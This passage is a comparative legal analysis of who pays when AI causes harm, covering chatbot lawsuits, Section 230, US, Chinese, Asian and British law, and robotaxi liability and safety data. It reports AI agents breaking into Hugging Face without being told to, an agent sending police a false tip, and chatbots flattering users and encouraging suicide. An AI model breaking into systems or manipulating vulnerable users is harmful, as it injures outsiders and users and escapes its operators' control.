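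Conway's ruling takes the same approach, and the later lawsuits seem written to fit it. The lawyers who petitioned to combine the California cases criticize ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its flattery, its human-like manner and the ways it keeps users talking. These are design choices, so a court can find them defective without deciding whether any particular sentence ChatGPT wrote was wrong.

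The triage patient can't use that approach as easily, because the chatbot didn't flatter him or keep him talking. The content of its advice hurt him. He would have to argue that the firm should have built in a check for known emergencies, or that a triage chatbot is a tool, like an aeronautical chart. Both arguments seem good, but they would be weaker if he had asked a general-purpose chatbot about his symptoms, because its maker could compare it to a reference book.

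Google has argued in another case that chatbot outputs are too changeable for product liability. The argument has some merit, because two users never get quite the same product, but the company chooses the model, training and safeguards, which are the same for everybody. In lawsuits against social media companies, a federal judge has let negligent design claims proceed by considering what a feature does rather than whether it is tangible, according to McGuireWoods, a law firm. More than 2,200 of those cases were active in February 2026. A Los Angeles judge has also upheld a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google over a young woman's addiction to their platforms, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Juries can evidently accept that the design of an online service injured someone.

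If judges refuse to call chatbots products, claimants can still argue negligence, though they would need the company's internal records. American procedure helps because each side can demand documents from the other before trial, and lawyers often work for a share of the damages. At least in California, the patient would also have a financial reason to pursue the software firm, because the state's limit on what a clinic has to pay for pain and suffering doesn't apply to software firms.

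Legislators could settle the question. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state law that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Courts could hold several companies jointly liable. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim with a four-year time limit and ban contract terms that waive it, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

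### Immunity for online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields companies from liability for what other people post on their websites. If it covered chatbots too, most of these lawsuits would fail, however harmful the conversations were.

Section 230 protects a company only for information that someone else provided, not for information the company helped to create. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which is a strong reason to think the law doesn't apply. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. The best argument that it does is that a model only rearranges what people wrote in its training data. That argument is more convincing when an AI search tool quotes a web page than when a chatbot holds a long personal conversation.

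Courts have also narrowed the immunity for ordinary platforms. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that it didn't protect TikTok against claims that its features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). The claims were about the algorithms that keep children scrolling, not about particular videos. A chatbot company has a weaker case for immunity than TikTok because it supplies the words as well as the design. Free speech is probably its better defence, and Conway's ruling left open whether that defence applies.

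### Lawsuits by state governments

In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They mainly allege that the company told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states' examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

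These cases could avoid the problem that makes *Raine* difficult, because under most state consumer laws an attorney general has to show that a company misled people, not that its product caused a particular death. But much of the money may go to the state, so a victim will often still need a separate claim. Nine state courts will consider many of the same accusations, which gives OpenAI a reason to seek a common settlement, as Meta did with the states in August.

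All eight states cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That claim could show whether ordinary state law already applies to a model in testing.

### Attempts to override state law

Because so much American liability law comes from the states, companies and their allies have tried to get the federal government to override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The AI company xAI sued Colorado over its law on automated decisions, partly on free speech grounds, and the department asked to intervene in the case on 24 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

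Even if these challenges succeed, they are unlikely to stop lawsuits like Garcia's or Raine's. The order targets laws written for AI, while their claims rest on general tort law, which covers products of all kinds. Congress could override tort law too, and in medicine it already has in part. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients can't bring most state claims over medical devices that passed the strictest federal review. Most AI medical software goes through lighter review, which usually leaves those claims open.

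Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override them before persuading Lori Trahan, according to LawAI. They published a draft in June 2026, but Trahan's revised bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in force. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would override some state AI rules, but it would also require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and its exceptions might leave much state law in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

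Some states have considered protecting developers from liability. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for the most serious harms if it published safety protocols or agreed to follow EU safety requirements. The bill would encourage developers to publish a plan but remove much of their financial reason to make it a good one. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite, because a company's published plan can become evidence against it. Illinois passed a different frontier law, SB 315, that year.

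### The draft SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would instead create a federal rule making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill in November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. It mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but not compensation.

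The clause would fill a gap in current law. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The main federal hacking law generally lets victims sue only someone who intentionally accessed a computer. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that when an AI agent is used to access a computer, this law treats a person, not the agent, as the one who accessed it. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person. A rule that made the developer responsible would spare victims from having to work that out.

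It would do much less for the people now suing chatbot companies.

| Case | Would the clause probably help? |
|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, because the developer didn't intend it and the victim was an outsider |
| An agent sends police a false tip and they arrest an innocent man | Yes, if the final text covers indirect harm |
| A user dies after talking to a chatbot | No, because the user isn't a third party |
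| A user kills someone after talking to a chatbot | Doubtful, because a person did the killing |
| The triage chatbot underrates an emergency | Doubtful, because giving advice is what the firm intended it to do |

The outcome of doubtful cases will depend on the clause's wording, which could still change. If a developer can avoid liability by proving that it was careful, the clause would be a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed.

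The bill is a discussion draft, so its sponsors will have to introduce it in the new Congress in 2027. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably have to rely on state tort law until the end of 2028 or later.

### China's fault rule

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a general rule that people pay for harm they cause through fault. It also imposes strict liability for defective products, and the victim can sue either the manufacturer or the seller. A chatbot developer's liability depends heavily on which rule applies.

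The Hangzhou Internet Court chose the fault rule in a case reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a man false information about a university campus. When he objected, it generated text defending the information and promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost.

The court's reasoning had several steps:

1. An AI system isn't a legal person, so its promise of money didn't bind the company.
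2. The chatbot was a service rather than a product, so strict liability didn't apply. The court added that strict liability could burden developers too heavily and hold back the industry.
3. The company had taken reasonable care. It had warned users that answers could be wrong and had used accepted methods to make them more accurate.
4. The man hadn't shown that the false answer caused him any loss.

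The first step contrasts with cases elsewhere. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour its chatbot's wrong information about fares, and a German court has also refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper (2026). The difference is partly due to the facts of the cases. A passenger can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to give correct fares, but few people would expect a chatbot to be able to commit its developer to paying them.

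The second step matters much more for victims, and shows a court giving weight to the industry's growth in deciding who bears a loss. But the ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, the harm was trivial, and the case involved a general-purpose chatbot. The judges might expect more care from a company that sells medical advice.

The diabetic patient could have a better claim against a Chinese clinic. The Civil Code lets a patient injured by a defective medical device claim from the hospital without showing that anyone was careless, and the hospital can then recover the money from the manufacturer. But software that only processes typed symptoms may not count as a medical device. If it doesn't, he would need to prove malpractice, although a court presumes the hospital was at fault if the hospital hides or destroys his records.

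The Chinese government has changed little about compensation since 2025. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a comprehensive AI law, but the plan for 2025 did not. The government still regulates services before harm occurs. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules that would require a human to take over the conversation when a user talks about suicide with a companion chatbot. In the United States, similar demands have come largely from bereaved families in court, although California has also passed a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue.

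The United States and China are the two countries that build frontier models, and the United States has about twice China's estimated share of AI users and less settled law. American companies can't yet know whether the law treats their chatbots as products, while Chinese companies have at least a first answer. That answer is worse for victims, however. The Hangzhou claimant got his decision within months, while the Raines have waited more than a year without a ruling on their main claims. But the Raines have much stronger tools for getting evidence and a chance of far higher damages. The prospect of those damages may already be making American developers more careful. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued.

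### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have both passed laws to promote AI, but neither law includes rules on who compensates an injured person. Japan's 2025 act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. South Korea's AI Basic Act may help an injured patient indirectly, because the patient could cite a breach of its risk-management duties as evidence of carelessness.

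Both countries also have strict product liability laws that apply to "movable" goods. Software inside a blood sugar meter is covered as part of the meter, but on the usual reading a chatbot that a clinic uses over the internet isn't covered. Strict liability for the same wrong advice could therefore depend on whether the software was part of a physical product.

South Korea's product law is the stronger of the two. A claimant must show that they were using the product normally, that the harm came from something within the manufacturer's control, and that such harm doesn't usually happen without a defect. The court then presumes both the defect and the causal link, unless the manufacturer proves another cause. Parliament added this rule in 2017, after victims of a humidifier disinfectant struggled to prove how it had harmed them. The disinfectant had killed many people, and the first deaths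 had occurred years before the change. Parliament also allowed damages of up to three times the loss against manufacturers that knew of a serious danger and did nothing.

Japan's courts have been inventive in malpractice cases. In 2003 its Supreme Court ruled on a case against a doctor who had failed to send a seriously ill boy to a hospital in time. The boy couldn't prove that a prompt transfer would have prevented his brain damage, but the court held that the doctor would still have to pay something if there was a considerable possibility that it would have.

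That rule could help the diabetic patient a lot. Suppose he had arrived at the clinic later, when 60 out of 100 such patients would need intensive care even if they went straight to hospital, and 90 would need it if they went home. The delay would then have caused only a third of those 90 stays. An English court would probably give him nothing, because he would more likely than not have needed intensive care anyway. A Japanese court could still compensate him for the lost possibility of avoiding it, though usually with much less than his full loss. He would first have to show that the clinic had been careless in relying on the chatbot.

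Japan's economy ministry set up a study group in 2025 to explain how existing civil liability law applies to AI, rather than to replace that law. Its guidance doesn't bind judges, but a clinic can use it to judge whether a court is likely to expect a nurse to check a chatbot's advice. This kind of legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adoption in the WHO survey, so Japan may be trying to increase AI use by making liability more predictable.

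South Korea uses AI more than Japan, and its law is at least as settled. It has binding duties for risky uses and a statutory presumption for defective products, while Japan relies more on its courts and on guidance. The biggest uncertainty in both countries is whether software counts as a product. Either parliament could settle this by adding software to the legal definition, as the EU has done.

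### The United Arab Emirates and Singapore

The two heaviest users of AI both rely on general law, but of very different kinds. Singapore inherited the common law from Britain, so a patient normally has to prove negligence. Singapore has no general statute that makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but it bars businesses from using contract terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

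Singapore's one important court case about automated decisions arose from a 2017 fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, that caused trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the deals, and the company that had profited sued. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the contracts stood. To decide whether that company had known of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules but would work poorly for a modern AI agent, whose developer can't say in advance what it will do.

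Singapore's government has so far relied on guidance for AI agents. In its January 2026 framework, it asks companies to limit what an agent can reach, decide which actions need a person's approval, and keep people accountable for the result. The framework has no legal force, though a judge could use it to decide what a careful company would have done. Guidance is easy to update as agents change, but someone harmed by an agent can't sue a company just for ignoring it. For some online harms, including fake intimate images made with AI, parliament passed a law in November 2025 that lets victims sue the people responsible and platforms that fail to act.

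The United Arab Emirates replaced its 1985 civil code in June 2026. The old code drew on Islamic legal principles and based liability on harm rather than fault. People had to compensate anyone they harmed, even if they were too young to understand what they were doing. Those in charge of machinery, or of things that needed special care, were also liable for any harm these caused unless it was unavoidable. A judge could plausibly have applied that rule to a hospital's AI system without requiring the patient to explain how the software worked.

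Under the old code, claims for indirect harm were harder to win because the claimant usually had to show some wrongdoing. If one person caused the harm directly and another indirectly, the person who caused it directly normally paid. The chatbot's advice reached the patient through a receptionist, so the software firm could have argued that the clinic was the direct cause. The patient might still have been compensated, because health workers in the Emirates must carry malpractice insurance, but the firm would have had less reason to improve its product.

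No court is known to have applied either code to a chatbot's advice, and judges have had very little time to interpret the new one. The Emirates' two main financial centres, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own courts and use English-style law, so liability can depend on where a company and its contract are based. None of the three systems has a general rule on compensation for AI harm.

The Emirates has slightly more AI users than Singapore and clearly less settled law, partly because its main courts don't treat earlier judgments as binding and publish fewer of them. Even so, a rule that starts from harm could help the patient more than Singapore's, which makes him prove carelessness. But a Singaporean lawyer could better estimate his chances, and a Singaporean clinic could more easily tell what precautions it needs.

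Both countries have the same problem if the fault lies in the underlying model. As Schwab and colleagues write, countries without frontier developers have to govern models built by companies they can't license or tax. The patient may win against an American developer in a local court and then have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. A local clinic or software firm is easier to sue, so deployers may pay for faults that only the developer could have fixed.

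### Britain

Britain's 1987 product liability law is based on a European directive that the EU has now replaced. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods, but it is uncertain whether software on its own counts as goods. From December 2026, a patient in Germany who is harmed by a new triage chatbot can rely on a law that explicitly covers software, while a patient in London will still face that uncertainty. A patient in Belfast may be better off than one in London, because the EU's product liability rules still apply in Northern Ireland after Brexit.

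English negligence law, by contrast, could deal with the patient's case quite well. In 2010 a man with a head injury went to a hospital in Croydon, where a receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, though a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the hospital owed him a duty not to give misleading information, and that it made no difference that a receptionist had given it.

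The hospital would probably owe much the same duty if the words had come from a chatbot instead of the receptionist. It would be harder to decide whether the hospital was careless to buy and use the chatbot. If a regulator had cleared it and it usually performed well, the hospital might have a good defence, and the patient would have to look for carelessness at the software firm. The old law therefore deals better with obvious mistakes by a person or an institution than with software that fails even though everyone was reasonably careful.

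The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to English law, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. It asked how courts should deal with systems that act autonomously and whose decisions nobody can explain, and warned that in some cases no person might be liable. It raised, but did not recommend, the idea of giving some AI systems legal personality so that a victim could sue the system itself. That would help only if the law also required the system to hold money or insurance, because otherwise it could not pay damages.

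The Commission has also begun a review of product liability, including how it should apply to software and AI. Such reviews usually take several years, and the government then has to accept the recommendations and find time for a bill. Britain may not decide whether AI software is a product until close to 2030, although a larger share of its population uses AI than in the United States or South Korea.

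## What self-driving cars show about passing the law before or after deployment

In 2018, Parliament decided who pays when a self-driving car injures someone, before any such cars were on sale in Britain, though the country still has no clear rule for injuries caused by chatbots. Germany also legislated early for self-driving cars. Neither country is known to have a regular driverless taxi service in late 2026. In the United States and China, companies run more than 8,000 robotaxis in over 20 cities, according to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026). Most of them run in places that had no special liability rule when the cars arrived.

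Self-driving cars are a better test than chatbots of whether early laws slow deployment, because anyone can count the vehicles, and a serious crash usually leaves a police report and an insurance claim. The evidence from cars suggests that strict approval rules slow deployment, but it gives much less reason to think that clear liability rules do.

### Who pays when nobody is driving

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. She might claim from the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it), the keeper's insurer, the manufacturer of the car or its software, or the operator whose staff watch the cars remotely. One company can play several of these roles. Waymo, for example, develops the driving software and runs most of its own fleet.

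In Germany, the cyclist would claim directly from the keeper's insurer. German keepers have been strictly liable for accidents since 1909, and a software fault doesn't exempt them. The 2021 statute that allowed driverless cars in approved areas kept this rule and created the role of technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. German law presumes that a human driver was at fault, but the cyclist would have to prove that the supervisor was careless. She would rarely need to, because the insurer pays anyway. The limit on compensation for injuries is €10 million, twice the limit for ordinary cars. The 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, assumed that private citizens wouldn't be keepers of such cars in the foreseeable future, so a company's insurer would normally pay.

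*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that after insurers pay a claim, they often fail to recover the money from manufacturers because they can't prove a software fault and have limited access to the data. Keepers then pay for manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums, and manufacturers have less reason to prevent those mistakes. This would hardly matter for a company like Waymo that keeps its own cars, but it matters more for Hochbahn, Hamburg's public transport company, which is testing vehicles made by Holon. Germany's new product liability law may help, since it covers software and makes complex defects easier to prove.

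Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 produces a similar result in a different way. If an insured car was driving itself, the insurer pays the cyclist and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the owner had skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer would still have to pay the cyclist but might be able to recover the money from the owner.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds duties to keep the cars safe. Each type of car needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives. The car must drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A licensed operator must oversee cars with nobody in charge inside. If someone inside can take over, prosecutors generally can't charge that person for how the car drove itself. The government allowed for small pilot services from spring 2026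 and aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

California has no special liability rule for self-driving cars. A cyclist injured by one would have to show that the car was defective or the company careless, but she would know whom to sue, and the state requires companies to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent funds. Under Shenzhen's 2022 local rules, the owner or manager of a driverless car must pay first but can recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Dubai's 2023 law puts the operator in much the same position. Singapore has required insurance or a deposit for trials since 2017 but has no special rule on who is liable.

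### Which came first

| Place | Rule on who pays for a driverless crash | First paid driverless rides | Vehicles, latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2018 | None known | Pilots only |
| Germany | 2021, based on a rule from 1909 | None | 20 test buses in Hamburg, with safety drivers |
| Phoenix | No special rule | 2020 | More than 500 (Waymo) |
| San Francisco | No special rule | 2022 | More than 1,200 (Waymo) |
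| China | 2022 (Shenzhen) | 2022 (Wuhan and Chongqing) | Perhaps 4,000 nationwide |
| United Arab Emirates | 2023 (Dubai) | 2025 (Abu Dhabi) | About 100 in Abu Dhabi in late 2025 |
| Singapore | No special rule | None known | 100 to 150 planned by the end of 2026 |

The figures for Phoenix and San Francisco come from a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The Chinese figure is Kizilirmak's total minus Waymo's fleet, so it includes some cars from smaller American companies.

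Waymo is growing quickly. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by late October it was in 15 metropolitan areas. It has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would require doubling its fleet in little more than two months. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

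American states have written some of their rules for driverless cars after the cars were already on the road. Until July 2026, California police had no formal way to cite a driverless car's manufacturer for a traffic violation. Texas began requiring state permission for driverless services in 2026, when Waymo already had a large fleet in Austin.

Chinese cities usually widen their permits in stages. A company starts with someone at the wheel, then moves that person to another seat, and finally takes them out of the car. Wuhan became the centre of Baidu's driverless service well before the city's law on self-driving cars took effect in 2025. Abu Dhabi and Singapore each began in a small area. Abu Dhabi's first paid driverless rides were on Yas Island, and Singapore chose Punggol, a housing district, for shuttles with safety operators on board.

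Germany is the clearest case of a country that has a law for driverless vehicles but no driverless service. In April 2026, five years after parliament passed the statute, no vehicle in the country had an operating permit for driverless use. In Hamburg, Hochbahn and Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia each use ten buses that still carry safety drivers. More than 1,000 people can now book Moia's rides, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*, and the trial will run until June 2027.

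### What else could explain the order

Germany introduced its liability rule alongside a demanding approval system. A company needs a permit for the vehicle, approval of the area where it will run, registration for the road and a passenger transport licence. Kizilirmak considers the long pilot phase an understandable result of asking for proof of safety before expansion. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, complains in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies have to prove the same things twice and inspect each vehicle fully every 90 days. Its members would benefit from lighter rules. Neither complaint is about who pays for accidents.

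The parliament's researchers conclude that, according to studies and industry, the biggest obstacle to deployment is the lack of common international rules and technical standards. A manufacturer can't easily sell the same car elsewhere, and EU approval for driverless vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500 a year. In their chapter on liability, however, the researchers say the main obstacle is the unsettled division of costs between insurers and manufacturers. If they are right about that, liability law is slowing deployment where the law is still unclear, rather than where it firmly protects victims.

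Legal permission may also do little if customers don't want the product. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both won German approval for cars that can drive themselves on some roads while the driver looks away. The systems cost about €6,000 extra, and Mercedes-Benz's worked only up to 95 km/h and BMW's only up to 60 km/h. In early 2026 both companies said they would drop the systems, citing high costs and weak demand.

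Company location probably matters a lot. Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are American, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are Chinese, and most of them started near their engineers. They also had far more money. Waymo raised $5 billion of debt in autumn 2026, about 80 times the original budget of the Hamburg project. Volkswagen does, however, spend more on self-driving than its share of that project. Phoenix's wide, dry streets were an easy place to start, but easy roads are only part of the explanation, because Waymo's largest fleet is in hilly, crowded San Francisco.

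Volkswagen is an exception to the pattern of starting at home. In July 2026 it was offering free rides with safety operators in Hamburg while planning American launches with Uber and the shuttle company Beep (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). This suggests that the size of the American market, its rules or both attract foreign companies.

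Waymo plans to start a commercial service in Munich towards the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists England and Singapore among its other planned destinations. If Waymo keeps to its timetable, Munich will get the service about seven years after Phoenix, with a compensation rule already in place. In December 2026 the German transport minister proposed a new permit for commercial services with safety staff on board (Knauth, 2026, *Bilger will beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland Tempo machen*). Germany is therefore trying to speed up deployment mainly by changing its approval system.

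### Whether the cars are safer than human drivers

How much harm waiting does depends on how safe the cars are. Waymo has by far the most public evidence, and it is favourable. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims against human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have faced about 26 bodily injury claims. It had two, which is 92 percent fewer. With so few claims, Waymo may have been lucky, and its true average could be higher. But if that average were seven, two or fewer claims would occur only about 3 percent of the time, and seven would still be about 70 percent fewer than at the human rate.

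Waymo also publishes a running comparison of its crashes with police-reported crashes in the same cities. By September 2025 the comparison covered 127 million miles and showed about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. The company now adds 50 million miles every quarter, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety advantage has not shrunk as the company has grown.

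These comparisons have several limits:

- Waymo's employees did much of the work. Outsiders can check the crash reports, because federal rules require companies to file them, but the result also depends on how the researchers adjust for human crashes that nobody reports to the police.
- Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are without a passenger, according to Hubbard. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. This flatters Waymo in counts of injury crashes. It affects liability claims less, since drivers don't claim against themselves.
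- The cars drive in mapped areas and mostly in mild weather, so the results may not hold for a winter in Munich.
- The results say little about other companies' cars.

Deaths are still too rare to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. About 1.25 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the formula used earlier for rare faults, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo now drives that far in about 15 months. But its cars have already been in a few fatal crashes, apparently caused by other drivers, so it will need more miles.

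Wide use has also revealed faults that testing missed. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software that December, after an earlier update failed to fix the problem. In the same month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Because the cars run the same software, a situation that confuses one of them can stop many at once.

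### The Cruise accident and the Tesla verdict

In October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Within months the company had stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, and its fines came to about $2 million. Losing its permits and the trust of officials hurt it much more than damages did. This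 gave its rivals an obvious reason to be more open with regulators, but nobody has measured whether they were.

The Tesla case concerned Autopilot, which assists drivers but requires them to keep watching the road. In Florida in 2019, a driver using Autopilot reached for his phone and drove into a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury blamed the driver for two-thirds of the harm and Tesla for one-third. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The company had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Crash data mattered at the trial, and the victims' lawyers had to hire an expert to recover some of it, which Tesla said it couldn't find.

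Tesla contested the verdict but settled several similar cases in the following months instead of facing more juries. In early 2026 it also stopped using the name Autopilot in its marketing in California. The state had threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars there because the name misled customers, so the threat probably explains that change better than the verdict. In both cases, a regulator that could stop sales or services seems to have changed a company's behaviour faster than a court could.

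### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Paying the victim first would work for some chatbots. A clinic's malpractice insurer could compensate the diabetic patient without waiting to find out whose software was at fault, then recover the money from the chatbot firm or the developer of its model. Germany's experience suggests that such a rule also needs to give the insurer access to the developer's records, or clinics will pay for developers' mistakes.

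This would do little for someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms at home. Drivers in most countries have had to carry insurance for decades, so lawmakers could build rules for self-driving cars on an existing system. But few people who use a chatbot have insurance against the harm it does. The developer would have to buy the insurance instead, and insurers still know much less about chatbot injuries than about crashes.

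The reporting rule for self-driving cars may be the easiest part to copy. Companies in the United States must report qualifying crashes whether or not their software was to blame, which is why outsiders can compare their cars with human drivers. Under California's AI law, developers first decide whether an event was serious enough to report. A broader duty for chatbots would still miss most injuries, because when a patient goes home and gets worse, there is no visible accident to report. To measure how often chatbots cause injuries, hospitals would have to ask new patients whether they had followed advice from AI, and someone would have to count the conversations that caused no harm.

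Licensing by area is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models than to robotaxis, which have to be physically brought to each city, because a developer can release a model in a hundred countries on the same day. A medical regulator could still limit a triage chatbot to 20 clinics for the first year and compare its advice with that of nurses. There is no similar comparison for a general-purpose model as a whole, because it might be safer than a nurse at spotting a stroke but more dangerous than a friend in a conversation about suicide.
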